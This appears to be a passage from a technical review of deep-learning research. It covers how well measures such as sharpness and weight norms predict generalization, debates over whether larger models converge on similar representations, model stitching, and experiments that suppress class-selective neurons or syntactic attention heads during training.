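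| Measure | τ, all pairs | Ψ | Lowest Î |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness (relative changes) | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.054 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.024 |
| Gradient variance at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.000 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.013 |
| Spectral measure | −0.537 | −0.434 | 0.036 |
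| True gap plus noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.164 |

Sharpness performed best. Its τ of 0.484 means it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly, and its ψ was positive for all seven hyperparameters. Its lowest Î was less impressive, because sharpness removed only about 5% of the uncertainty about which network generalizes worse when the least favourable pair of hyperparameters was known, compared with 17% when none were known.

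The spectral measure did badly. It comes from a theorem in which a larger value permits a larger gap, but the networks with larger values had smaller gaps. Dropout may be part of the reason, because it reduced the gap while the norms grew. Much of the measure's information was also about depth, as its Î was around 0.22 conditional on batch size or width, and 0.08 conditional on depth.

An example in the group's appendix shows how much depth can distort a pooled score. They combined the norms of the layers in two ways, as a product and as a sum adjusted for depth. The two versions had identical scores for each of the six hyperparameters other than depth, but for depth one scored −0.909 and the other 0.913. That difference moved the pooled τ from −0.297 to 0.418, so a researcher who looked only at pooled correlations would have rejected one version and recommended the other.

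Jiang and colleagues call Ψ only a small step towards finding causes. They also say they lacked the resources to go beyond small convolutional networks and two image datasets.

### A real reversal in a contest

In 2020, Jiang and other researchers released about 150 trained networks for a contest they ran on predicting generalization. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found Simpson's paradox in these networks. They looked at two measures. The first, which describes scale, is the logarithm of each layer's largest eigenvalue (the square of its largest stretching factor), averaged over layers. The second, which describes shape, is the exponent α from fitting a curve of the form λ^(−α) to the distribution of each layer's eigenvalues λ, also averaged over layers. Theory suggests that smaller values of either measure should go with better networks.

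The second of the contest's two tasks had 54 networks in four groups, and all the networks in a group had the same depth. The outcome was test accuracy, so a successful measure should correlate negatively with it.

- The scale measure had the wrong sign within every group, with τ from 0.01 to 0.60. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, the trend reversed and agreed with the theory.
- The shape measure had the right sign within every group, with τ from −0.25 to −0.87. Pooling reversed that trend too, and it then contradicted the theory.

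Martin and Mahoney show the pooled reversals as plots and give no pooled coefficient, and a τ of 0.01 is hardly a trend. The first task, with 96 networks, had no reversal. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that the pooled figure or the within-group figure is always the right one. They argue that either can be correct, depending on the question. An engineer choosing between depths needs the trend across groups, while one tuning dropout at a fixed depth needs the trend within them.

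Martin and Mahoney also assessed a measure of their own, which multiplies scale and shape. It removed the paradox in the second task but did little in the first, where its τ was close to zero in five of the six groups and 0.70, with the wrong sign, in the other.

### Average success and worst-case failure

Suppose the three networks in each group of the six-network example differ in weight decay. Then ψ is +1 for weight decay and −1 for depth, and their average is 0. This average makes the measure look irrelevant, although the measure is perfectly informative when only weight decay varies and perfectly misleading when only depth varies.

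Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averages for this reason. If a theory claims to explain generalization, they argue, it should work in every situation it covers. They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and amounts of training data. An *environment* in their study is a pair of settings that differ in one respect, such as two layers against three. With ten random seeds for each setting, every environment provides 100 pairs of networks, and the *sign-error* of a measure C is the share of pairs that it puts in the wrong order:

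SE = ½ × average of [1 − sign(G′ − G) × sign(C′ − C)]

where G and G′ are the two gaps. They then took the worst sign-error over all environments in place of the mean.

Each of the 24 measures tested was wrong for every pair in at least one environment. When depth changed, many measures failed in most environments. The measures did better when the amount of training data changed, but even then some norms grew with more data in small, shallow networks while the generalization gap shrank.

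They also found that much of the apparent evidence was noise. Changing the width affected the gap by more than chance variation in only 328 of 4,000 width environments. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out pairs of networks whose gaps differed only by chance, so their scores partly reflected random ordering.

Judging a measure by its worst case is severe, because a single bad environment among thousands decides the result. This standard suits a claim about a universal cause better than a claim about a useful predictor. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that useful theories have limits, and they report that on SVHN alone some measures were fairly reliable in 90% of environments. Most networks in the first survey used dropout and none in the second did, which could also account for some of the disagreement between the surveys.

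Their paper also explains how a measure can predict well without being a cause. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by ten does not move its decision boundary, so the size of the weights has no effect on the error. Yet a *support vector machine*, which picks the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin, ends up with small weights when the classes are far apart, which is also when it makes few errors. The size of the weights predicts the error because both depend on how far apart the classes are. Intervening on the size after training would show that it does not affect the error.

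### Sharpness in modern networks

Sharpness was the best candidate in the 2019 survey, and its supporters had another argument. Training methods that deliberately seek flat regions often improve accuracy. That is suggestive, but such methods may also change other things about the network. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested the correlation again on larger networks, most of them transformers. They used *adaptive sharpness*, which scales each change to the weight it applies to:

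sharpness = the largest value of L(w + δ) − L(w), with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight i

Here L is the training loss, w the weights, δ the change and ρ a small fraction such as 0.002. The comparison included only networks with the same architecture, which should have made the test easier to pass.

- For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation with test error was near zero or negative.
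- For 72 classifiers based on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, sharpness did not identify the best on ordinary test images. On unusual images such as sketches, the flatter networks did worse.
- For 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned (trained further) on the same task with different random seeds, no correlation exceeded 0.04. This was not for lack of variation. On one set of out-of-distribution sentences, errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

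The BERT test is the best controlled of these because its networks share all their hyperparameters. Jiang and colleagues could not make this comparison because they had only one network per setting.

Andriushchenko and colleagues went back to CIFAR-10 to find out why the earlier result had disappeared, training 200 convolutional networks and 200 vision transformers. Among convolutional networks that shared augmentation settings, sharpness correlated strongly with test error. Across all 200 convolutional networks, the correlation fell to 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those that shared augmentation settings.

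They concluded that sharpness mostly reflects the learning rate. High learning rates lead to flatter networks. A high learning rate also tends to help a convolutional network trained from scratch generalize, so flatness correlates with a smaller generalization gap. During fine-tuning of CLIP, however, a high learning rate damages the features that CLIP had already learned, so flatness correlates with worse results on unusual images. The sign of the correlation changes with the effect of the learning rate, as one would expect if the learning rate were the confounder.

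This also weakens the case for Ψ. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that batch size and weight decay affect training in much the same way as the learning rate, by changing how much random noise is in the updates. The 2019 average includes a separate test for each of the three. Sharpness got three of its four highest scores on these tests (0.570, 0.741 and 0.762), and without them its average falls from 0.516 to 0.38.

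A small example in the same paper suggests that no single definition of sharpness will work everywhere. In a very simple network, average-case sharpness is a good predictor when only a few of the inputs matter, while worst-case sharpness is better suited to tasks where all of them do. Choosing the right definition therefore requires knowing something about the data in advance.

### Has any measure survived?

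Recent work has mostly added to the doubts. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, tested whether the measures stayed steady under small changes to training that barely affected test error. The path norm, one of the better norms in 2019, changed greatly. When they trained a convolutional network on pictures of clothing with one common optimizer, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as they increased the amount of data. With another optimizer, Adam, at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and went up and down. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised it above 100,000.

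A measure called PAC-Bayes, which is related to sharpness, was steadier under such changes. But it gave almost the same values for three datasets, even though the networks' errors on them differed widely.

One quantity did pass their tests, a bound calculated from the probability that a network with random weights would happen to fit the training labels. It tracked both the difficulty of the data and the benefit of more data. But two networks with the same architecture and training data get the same value even if their trained weights differ, so the bound cannot explain why one generalizes better than the other. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that it leaves out the effects of training.

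Researchers continue to propose new measures. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) reports that generalization error correlates with the effective number of dimensions in which a network's activations vary, and that the correlation is stronger in later layers. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* proposes a measure based on fractals. Neither deserves much weight until it has held up across optimizers, architectures and datasets, since sharpness also looked good in its first large survey. No measure calculated from the trained weights has yet held up in all of these tests, though sharpness still predicts test error among convolutional networks that share most of their training recipe.

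### Why related models are not independent observations

The usual formulas for statistical significance assume that observations are independent, but networks often aren't. Models from one developer share data and training methods, and models fine-tuned from one base inherit most of its weights. If one member of such a family is flat and accurate, the others probably are too, so counting each as a separate observation overstates the evidence.

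A standard approximation shows by how much. Suppose that n models fall into families of m members each, and that the measure and the behaviour are in fact unrelated. The survey is then about as informative as one with

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r_x × r_y)

independent models, where r_x is the correlation between members of the same family on the measure and r_y the same for the behaviour. With 60 models in six families of ten, and both correlations at 0.9, the result is 60 / 8.29, or about 7. Sixty independent models would need a correlation of about 0.25 to reach the usual 5% level of significance, and seven would need about 0.75. If family members were identical, the formula would give 6, the number of families.

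Studying more copies of one base model cannot show whether a result holds for other base models. Among the 72 CLIP classifiers, for example, flatter networks did worse on unusual images because CLIP's original features were good for such images and high learning rates disturbed them. With a weaker base model, the same survey might have given the opposite result.

Grids of hyperparameters have a similar limitation. Jiang and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment five times and obtained almost the same scores, so different random seeds would probably not have changed their conclusions. But every repetition used the same seven hyperparameters and three values of each. The 2.4 million pairs also come from only 2,187 networks, each of which appears in 2,186 pairs, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of the amount of evidence.

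Researchers can compare models within families, as Ψ does within sets of three, or average each family into a single observation. They can estimate uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of single models, and test a predictor on a family not used to choose it. The same precautions apply to similarity scores that grow with model size and to the grid of 270 small transformers that Li and colleagues trained. These precautions all require knowing which models are related, but developers of large models often do not publish enough about their training for outsiders to tell.

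## Whether larger models represent the world more alike

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks represent the world more alike as they become more capable. For example, a network trained only on photographs and a network trained only on text might both represent a cat as more similar to a dog than to a bus. They argued that photographs and sentences record the same world, so networks that model either one well enough will converge on the same statistical model of that world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

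A network's *representation* of an input is the list of activations that one of its layers computes for that input. To compare two networks, researchers check whether inputs with similar activations in one also have similar activations in the other, and summarise the result in a *representational similarity score*. They can't compare the lists entry by entry, because layers differ in width and the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary.

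### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues compared 78 existing vision models: 17 vision transformers of various sizes, 12 mid-sized convolutional networks (one of them never trained), and 49 small convolutional networks. They measured each model's competence by how many of 19 image tasks it solved, counting a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by this count and measured how similarly the models in each group represented 1,000 photographs. The most competent models were the most alike, while the weak ones varied.

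This comparison has few controls. The 49 small networks had nearly the same design, but each learned from a different set of images, some of them synthetic. The transformers were trained using a handful of popular methods and large photograph collections. If the competent groups consist mostly of transformers, their shared architecture and overlapping data could explain the similarity without any general tendency to converge.

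The comparison between vision and language is harder to explain in this way. The group took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to the vision transformers and the captions to language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA), and compared the representations. Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of the vision models. Those with more similar representations also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But the highest similarity was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the group left open whether the remaining gap was due to noise or real differences.

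They also gave a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. The ideal network of this kind gives observations a and b a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If photographs and descriptions each record every event in a one-to-one code, these probabilities are the same for both, and so are the ideal similarities. Real photographs and captions are not one-to-one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that models with different information cannot converge completely.

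### Counting shared neighbours

Their score is the *mutual nearest-neighbour* score. For each item i, list the k items with the most similar activations in model A, do the same for model B, and count the overlap:

score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose each model has only one activation, so it places every item on a line, and let k = 2. The positions here are invented.

| Item | Position in A | Two nearest in A | Position in B | Two nearest in B | Shared |
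|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0 | pear, car | 0 | pear, cat | 1 |
| Pear | 1 | apple, car | 1 | apple, cat | 1 |
| Car | 4 | bus, pear | 7 | bus, cat | 1 |
| Bus | 5 | car, pear | 8 | car, cat | 1 |
| Cat | 10 | bus, car | 5 | car, bus | 2 |

The models share six of ten neighbours, so the score is 0.6. This is only slightly above chance, because each item has only four possible neighbours and two unrelated models would average 2/4 = 0.5. In general, the chance level for k neighbours among n items is k / (n − 1). Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours and 1,024 items, which gives a chance level of about 0.01, so their score of 0.16 is far above chance but far below full agreement.

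*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the whole table of similarities. Let K_ij be the similarity of items i and j in one model, after subtracting the average activations, and L_ij the same for the other. Then

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

which also runs from 0 to 1. With one activation per item, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two columns of positions, or 0.39 in the table. Now move the cat in model A from 10 to 100. Every item keeps the same two neighbours, so the neighbour score between the old and new versions of A is 1. CKA between them is only 0.77, because it depends on how far apart the items are as well as on which are closest.

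Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They preferred the neighbour score, arguing that it may not matter exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The argument is reasonable, but they chose the score after seeing the CKA result. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists the trend's dependence on this one kind of score as an unsolved puzzle about the hypothesis.

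### High scores for networks with nothing in common

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) objected in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks' representations share no structure.

One cause is width. If two networks each produce d random, unrelated activations for n inputs, their average CKA is about d / (d + n − 1), according to the project page for *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.43 for a width of 768 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096. In a very wide layer, random lists of activations are all about equally unlike one another. The two networks' similarity tables then show the same pattern, in which each input resembles only itself, and CKA counts this as agreement. The neighbour score does not have this problem because its chance level does not depend on width.

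Depth is the other cause. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. The highest of a set of noisy scores tends to rise with the number of scores, just as the highest of ten dice averages 5.8 while a single die averages 3.5. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their highest score tends to be higher.

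Width and depth are therefore confounders, since larger language models are usually wider, deeper and more capable.

### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both with a *permutation baseline*. They shuffled the captions so that each image had a random partner, recalculated the similarity for every pair of layers, and took the maximum as before. A shuffle leaves the widths, depths and activations of both models intact and destroys only the correspondence between images and captions. After a few hundred shuffles they set a threshold t that chance exceeds about 5% of the time, and defined

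calibrated score = (observed score − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if the observed score is below t.

A trend in raw scores can disappear after calibration. In an invented example, a small model scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large one scores 0.82 with a threshold of 0.80. The raw score is higher for the large model, but the calibrated score is 0.10 for both (0.05 / 0.50 for the small model and 0.02 / 0.20 for the large one).

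The group then repeated the comparison of vision and language models, with 204 pairs formed from 12 language models and 17 vision models. They measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. (They calculated the Procrustes figures, which show how well one set of points fits another after rotation, on a smaller set of pairs.)

| Similarity score | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
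|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA (version corrected for sample size) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still more alike than chance on both global and local scores, but the growth in global similarity mostly vanished. Capability is a property of the 12 language models, not of the pairs, and with 12 independent models a correlation would need to be about 0.58, rather than 0.45, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 12 models also come from only three families, so even the surviving correlations rest on less evidence than 204 independent pairs would provide.

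The trend in shared neighbours, which was the main evidence in 2024, held up in the re-analysis. The re-analysis therefore challenges the original claim more than the original data. Gröger and colleagues describe their conclusion as a refinement, the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, according to which networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall layout. They add that networks do not agree on how close the neighbours are, because a version of CKA restricted to very short distances showed no similarity above chance. This last claim is less secure because the raw scores at that setting were all close to 1, and the measure may therefore have been unable to detect agreement.

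### How local is a neighbour?

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) challenges the remaining evidence on the grounds that models may agree on nearest neighbours because the dataset is small. In a set of 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles, so two models can agree on them because there is nothing closer to choose. In a set of millions, a vision model might pick cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model might pick captions about the same make of car.

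Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbours, k, at ten and enlarged the set. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Scores between models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable, so enlarging the set does not make every pair of models look different. The score between vision and language also stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the set. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the vision and language models share broad categories but little fine detail. They also conclude that the "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis is coarse, since ten neighbours among 1,024 is about 1% of the set.

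They also found that the relation between competence and alignment levels off for recent language models. This is a more direct problem for the hypothesis, which predicts that the trend will continue.

### Replies to the critics

EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from the critics' university, reports that the critics contacted Huh's group before publishing. Brbić called the response "very constructive", though this is the critics' description. In January 2026, before the re-analysis appeared, Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, told Quanta Magazine that half the community finds the hypothesis obvious and the other half finds it obviously wrong.

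Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) offer a more technical defence in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arguing that the permutation baseline can itself remove a real trend. The threshold comes from whichever pair of layers scores highest after shuffling. That pair may not be the one that matched best in the real data, and its chance score rises with the number of dimensions the activations effectively use. In the LLaMA family, calibrating the maximum score across layer pairs turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. When they instead calibrated one fixed layer, either in the middle of the network or at the end, the trend stayed positive. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems fair but is a much weaker claim than saying that it occurs.

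They reply to Koepke and colleagues that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger set, so at least part of the collapse reflects a change of scale. Both groups found that the score stays roughly stable when the number of neighbours, k, grows with the set. They disagree mainly about what this means, since Koepke and colleagues hold that identical representations would agree at every scale.

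*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tries to recover a global form of convergence by comparing structure without using distances. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the method finds the shortest network of links connecting all the items in each model and counts the links the two networks share. They found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the score, though meant to be global, mostly repeats the local one.

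Even perfect agreement between models would not show what their representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot show this because they measure only how activations vary together. For example, if two models group the same pictures, both might be representing cats, or both furry textures.

### Joining one network to another

*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's representation. The researcher runs an input through the first layers of network f, converts the resulting activations with a small *stitching layer* h, and feeds them into the remaining layers of network g:

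F(x) = g_late(h(f_early(x)))

Only h is trained, while the weights of f and g stay fixed. This is a form of activation patching in which the new activations come from another model. If F performs almost as well as g, the early layers of f must provide information that the late layers of g can use. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) explain in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that h has to be very simple because it is meant to align the two representations, not improve the model. A more powerful h could do much of the task itself.

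Huh and colleagues review the main stitching results. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places, and the combined network still worked well. Early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. Bansal and colleagues found that networks trained without labels were closely compatible with networks trained with labels. In 2022, Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear layer, and the combined model could caption images and answer questions about them. Another group combined an encoder for one human language with a decoder for another without training a stitching layer.

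These successes suggest more common structure than CKA does, and Bansal and colleagues say that stitching can lead to qualitatively different conclusions. One reason is that CKA is unaffected by rotating or uniformly scaling a representation, but a linear stitching layer can also undo unequal scaling. For example, multiplying one of 100 uncorrelated activations with equal variance by 100 gives a CKA of about 0.10 between the old and new versions, although a stitching layer can restore the original exactly by dividing that activation by 100. The neighbour score would drop too, because the enlarged activation would determine nearly all the distances.

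Stitching can also exaggerate similarity. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected late layers of small image classifiers to much earlier layers of others and still obtained high accuracy, although a classifier does most of its classification between such layers. They suspect that the stitching layer did not learn to reproduce the activations the receiving network normally gets, and may instead have found others that produce the right answers. A learned patch can mislead in the same way by activating a dormant pathway, because it too is trained to produce the right output.

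Researchers can test whether stitching accuracy reflects similarity by fitting the stitching layer to reproduce the receiving network's activations as closely as possible, without using the task. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) compares this direct matching with ordinary stitching. If stitching works only when the layer is trained on the task, the two representations are probably less alike than the accuracy suggests.

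Computing time is another limitation. Gröger and colleagues needed about 20 milliseconds to calibrate CKA for one pair of layers with 200 shuffles on an old graphics card, so they could compare two whole models in seconds. Stitching, by contrast, requires training a new layer for each pair. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of the field, also warns that stitching results can vary from one training run to the next.

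## Class-selective neurons and syntactic attention: preventing a structure from forming during training

Separately trained networks often develop the same kinds of internal structure. Image classifiers usually contain neurons that respond mainly to one class, such as cats, and BERT-style language models usually contain attention heads that link grammatically related words. The fact that these structures are common does not show that networks need them.

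Two groups tested whether networks need a structure by changing training so that it could not form normally. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) found that image classifiers did not need most of their class selectivity and sometimes improved when they lost some. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) found that language models without syntactic attention heads stayed worse at grammar.

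### Why ablating a finished network cannot answer the question

Ablating a component can hurt the network's performance just because the rest of the network adapted to it during training, even if the component does nothing useful.

Chen and colleagues caution against trusting ablations of trained models, because two components may each look essential when they only cancel each other out. Suppose a network's output is x + a − b, where x is a good signal and a is a crude one that the network relied on early in training. The network later learned x, but instead of deleting a, it developed b to cancel it. If x is 3 and both a and b are 2, the output is 3. Ablating a changes the output to 1, and ablating b changes it to 5, so each looks essential. But a network that had never developed either would still output 3.

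Leavitt and Morcos add the opposite risk, that redundancy hides a property the network needs.

A training-time intervention avoids both problems because the network never comes to depend on the structure. The usual method is to add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + strength × amount of the structure

Training lowers the sum of the ordinary loss and the penalty, so the network develops less of the structure unless the structure reduces the ordinary loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Researchers can also change the training data or the architecture, for example by training language models without inductive copying. All of these methods require new training runs for every setting, so they take far more compute than ablations.

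### Early evidence on selective neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly a neuron favours one class with the *selectivity index*:

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on all the other classes. In a convolutional network, each filter counts as one neuron, and its activation is averaged over the whole image. A neuron that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 4/8 = 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron with the same average on every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one class.

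A neuron with a low score can still be informative. With ten classes, a neuron that outputs 1 for five of them and 0 for the other five scores only 0.38, although it divides the classes perfectly into two groups.

Morcos and colleagues ablated neurons one at a time and compared the resulting damage with each neuron's selectivity. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity hardly predicted importance. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less, mainly because of the early layers. They also found that batch normalization, a common training technique that usually improves accuracy, made neurons less selective.

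They suggested that highly selective neurons might be harmful, but the evidence was indirect. Batch normalization changes many things besides selectivity, and other ablation studies reached different conclusions. According to Leavitt and Morcos, one study that removed neurons cumulatively instead of one at a time concluded that selectivity was beneficial.

### Training networks to be less selective, or more

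Leavitt and Morcos could put the index directly into the training loss because it is differentiable, which means that the training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects it:

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity)

They averaged the index over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the final layer, which has to be selective because it predicts the class. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each value of α.

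Their main network was ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, which they trained on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes.

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no detectable difference from ordinary training |
| 5 | higher than in ordinary training | about 25% |

Removing over a third of the selectivity improved accuracy by two percentage points, and removing two-thirds did no detectable harm. Beyond that, accuracy began to fall. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest reward tested.

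ResNet20, a similar network, showed no such benefit on CIFAR-10. Reducing its selectivity by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.22, did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly 2%. Rewarding selectivity again lowered accuracy, by 5% at α = 0.7.

Dead neurons, which never activate, could also explain that last result. ResNet20 networks trained for high selectivity contained many of them, so the networks might have performed poorly only because they had fewer working neurons. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with a type of neuron that cannot die. This eliminated the dead neurons, but most of the drop in performance remained.

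### Selectivity hidden in combinations of neurons

A network could also satisfy the penalty and still be selective. Suppose one neuron averages 3 on cats and 2 on every other class, while a second averages 2 on everything. Their selectivity indices are 0.2 and 0. But the next layer can easily subtract the second from the first, and the difference averages 1 on cats and 0 on every other class, which gives it a selectivity index of 1, the maximum.

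Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the most selective combinations of neurons. The selectivity they found fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not moved all of it into combinations. But it was always higher than the selectivity of single neurons, and in the last two convolutional layers it barely depended on the penalty. The networks probably kept much of the class information in those layers in a form that the index does not measure.

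They conclude that class selectivity in individual neurons is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This finding covers only individual neurons, so a classifier may still need directions that separate the classes. The experiment also tested only convolutional networks and fairly small images.

### Selectivity matters in the first epoch

It is puzzling that networks develop selective neurons if they do not need them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues looked for an explanation in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023). They measured selectivity in ResNet-50, a larger network trained on the full ImageNet collection, after every *epoch*, or pass through the training data. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in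 the last block of layers.

They then penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers with α = −20, far stronger than the penalties that had worked well in 2020. Networks penalised from the beginning did significantly worse throughout training, but those penalised from the end of the first epoch or later did almost as well as ordinary networks. With the mild penalty of α = −1, the starting point made little difference.

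This qualifies the 2020 conclusion. A trained network can work with little class selectivity in its early and middle layers, but strongly suppressing selectivity at the start of training interferes with learning. Networks recovered slowly, over 20 or more epochs, once the penalty was removed.

Ranadive and colleagues speculate that selective neurons give the network a crude shortcut at the start of training, when its early and late layers still represent images in similar ways. They acknowledge that the mechanism is unknown.

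The size of the penalty might also explain the result. If average selectivity were 0.35, as in ResNet18, a penalty of this strength would add 7 to the loss. A network guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a classification loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so at the start of training the penalty may have influenced the weights as much as the task did. A network that has already learned useful features might be less affected by any disturbance of that size, even one unrelated to selectivity. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs also made the networks worse, which is consistent with either explanation.

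### Attention heads that follow grammar

BERT learns by predicting the 15% of tokens that are hidden during training, using the text on both sides. In a phrase such as "builds ugly nests", grammar links "ugly" to "nests" and "nests" to "builds". Some of BERT's attention heads each specialise in one such relation. For example, one connects adjectives to their nouns and another connects verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this *syntactic attention structure*.

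To measure syntactic attention, the researchers looked at which word shared the most attention with a given word, in either direction, and treated it as the head's prediction of that word's grammatical partner. They selected the best head for each type of relation and calculated how often these heads were right. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher score, so random guessing would be right half the time.

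They trained three copies of BERT with different seeds and measured both quantities at successive checkpoints. They located each sudden improvement at the time t that maximised

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the quantity and Δ is a fixed number of training steps. If three successive readings were 10, 12 and 30, the value at the middle reading would be 18 − 2 = 16.

The same sequence appeared in all three copies. The training loss dropped steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attention structure jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off, and grammatical ability jumped shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling. Both jumps remained when the group replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones, so the choice of score had not caused them.

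The order is consistent with the structure enabling the ability, but something else that developed at the same time could have produced both. A survey of 25 public copies of BERT that differ only in their random seeds offered no support either, because copies with more syntactic attention were not significantly better at grammar or at predicting words.

A threshold could explain this lack of correlation. When the group rewarded the structure during training, grammar improved before the structure had finished developing, which suggests that a model needs only a certain amount of it. If all 25 copies had more than that amount, the differences between them would not affect grammar, and comparing them could not reveal that grammar depends on the structure.

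### Suppressing the structure throughout training

Chen and colleagues therefore trained new models with the loss

loss = prediction loss + λ × Σ [max A(i, j) + max A(j, i)]

The sum covers every pair of words that an automatic parser identifies as grammatically linked. A(i, j) is the attention that word i gives to word j, and each maximum is over all heads in all layers. Here a positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it.

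The table gives averages over three seeds. Lower is better for the loss, and higher is better for the other measures. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which the group fine-tuned the models.

| Training | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps | GLUE, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
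| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made the models worse at predicting words and at grammar, and neither of the two jumps clearly appeared. The difference in loss is far larger than chance would explain. The difference in grammar is less certain, at slightly under twice its standard error at both checkpoints. The timing is better evidence. When the group used the penalty to shift when the structure appeared, grammatical ability still appeared after it.

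The structure matters more for some tasks than for others. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models scored almost as well as ordinary ones on GLUE, and the researchers accept that these models eventually developed other ways to do some of what the structure normally does. Promoting the structure left performance on grammar roughly unchanged and made word prediction much worse.

### Suppressing it only briefly

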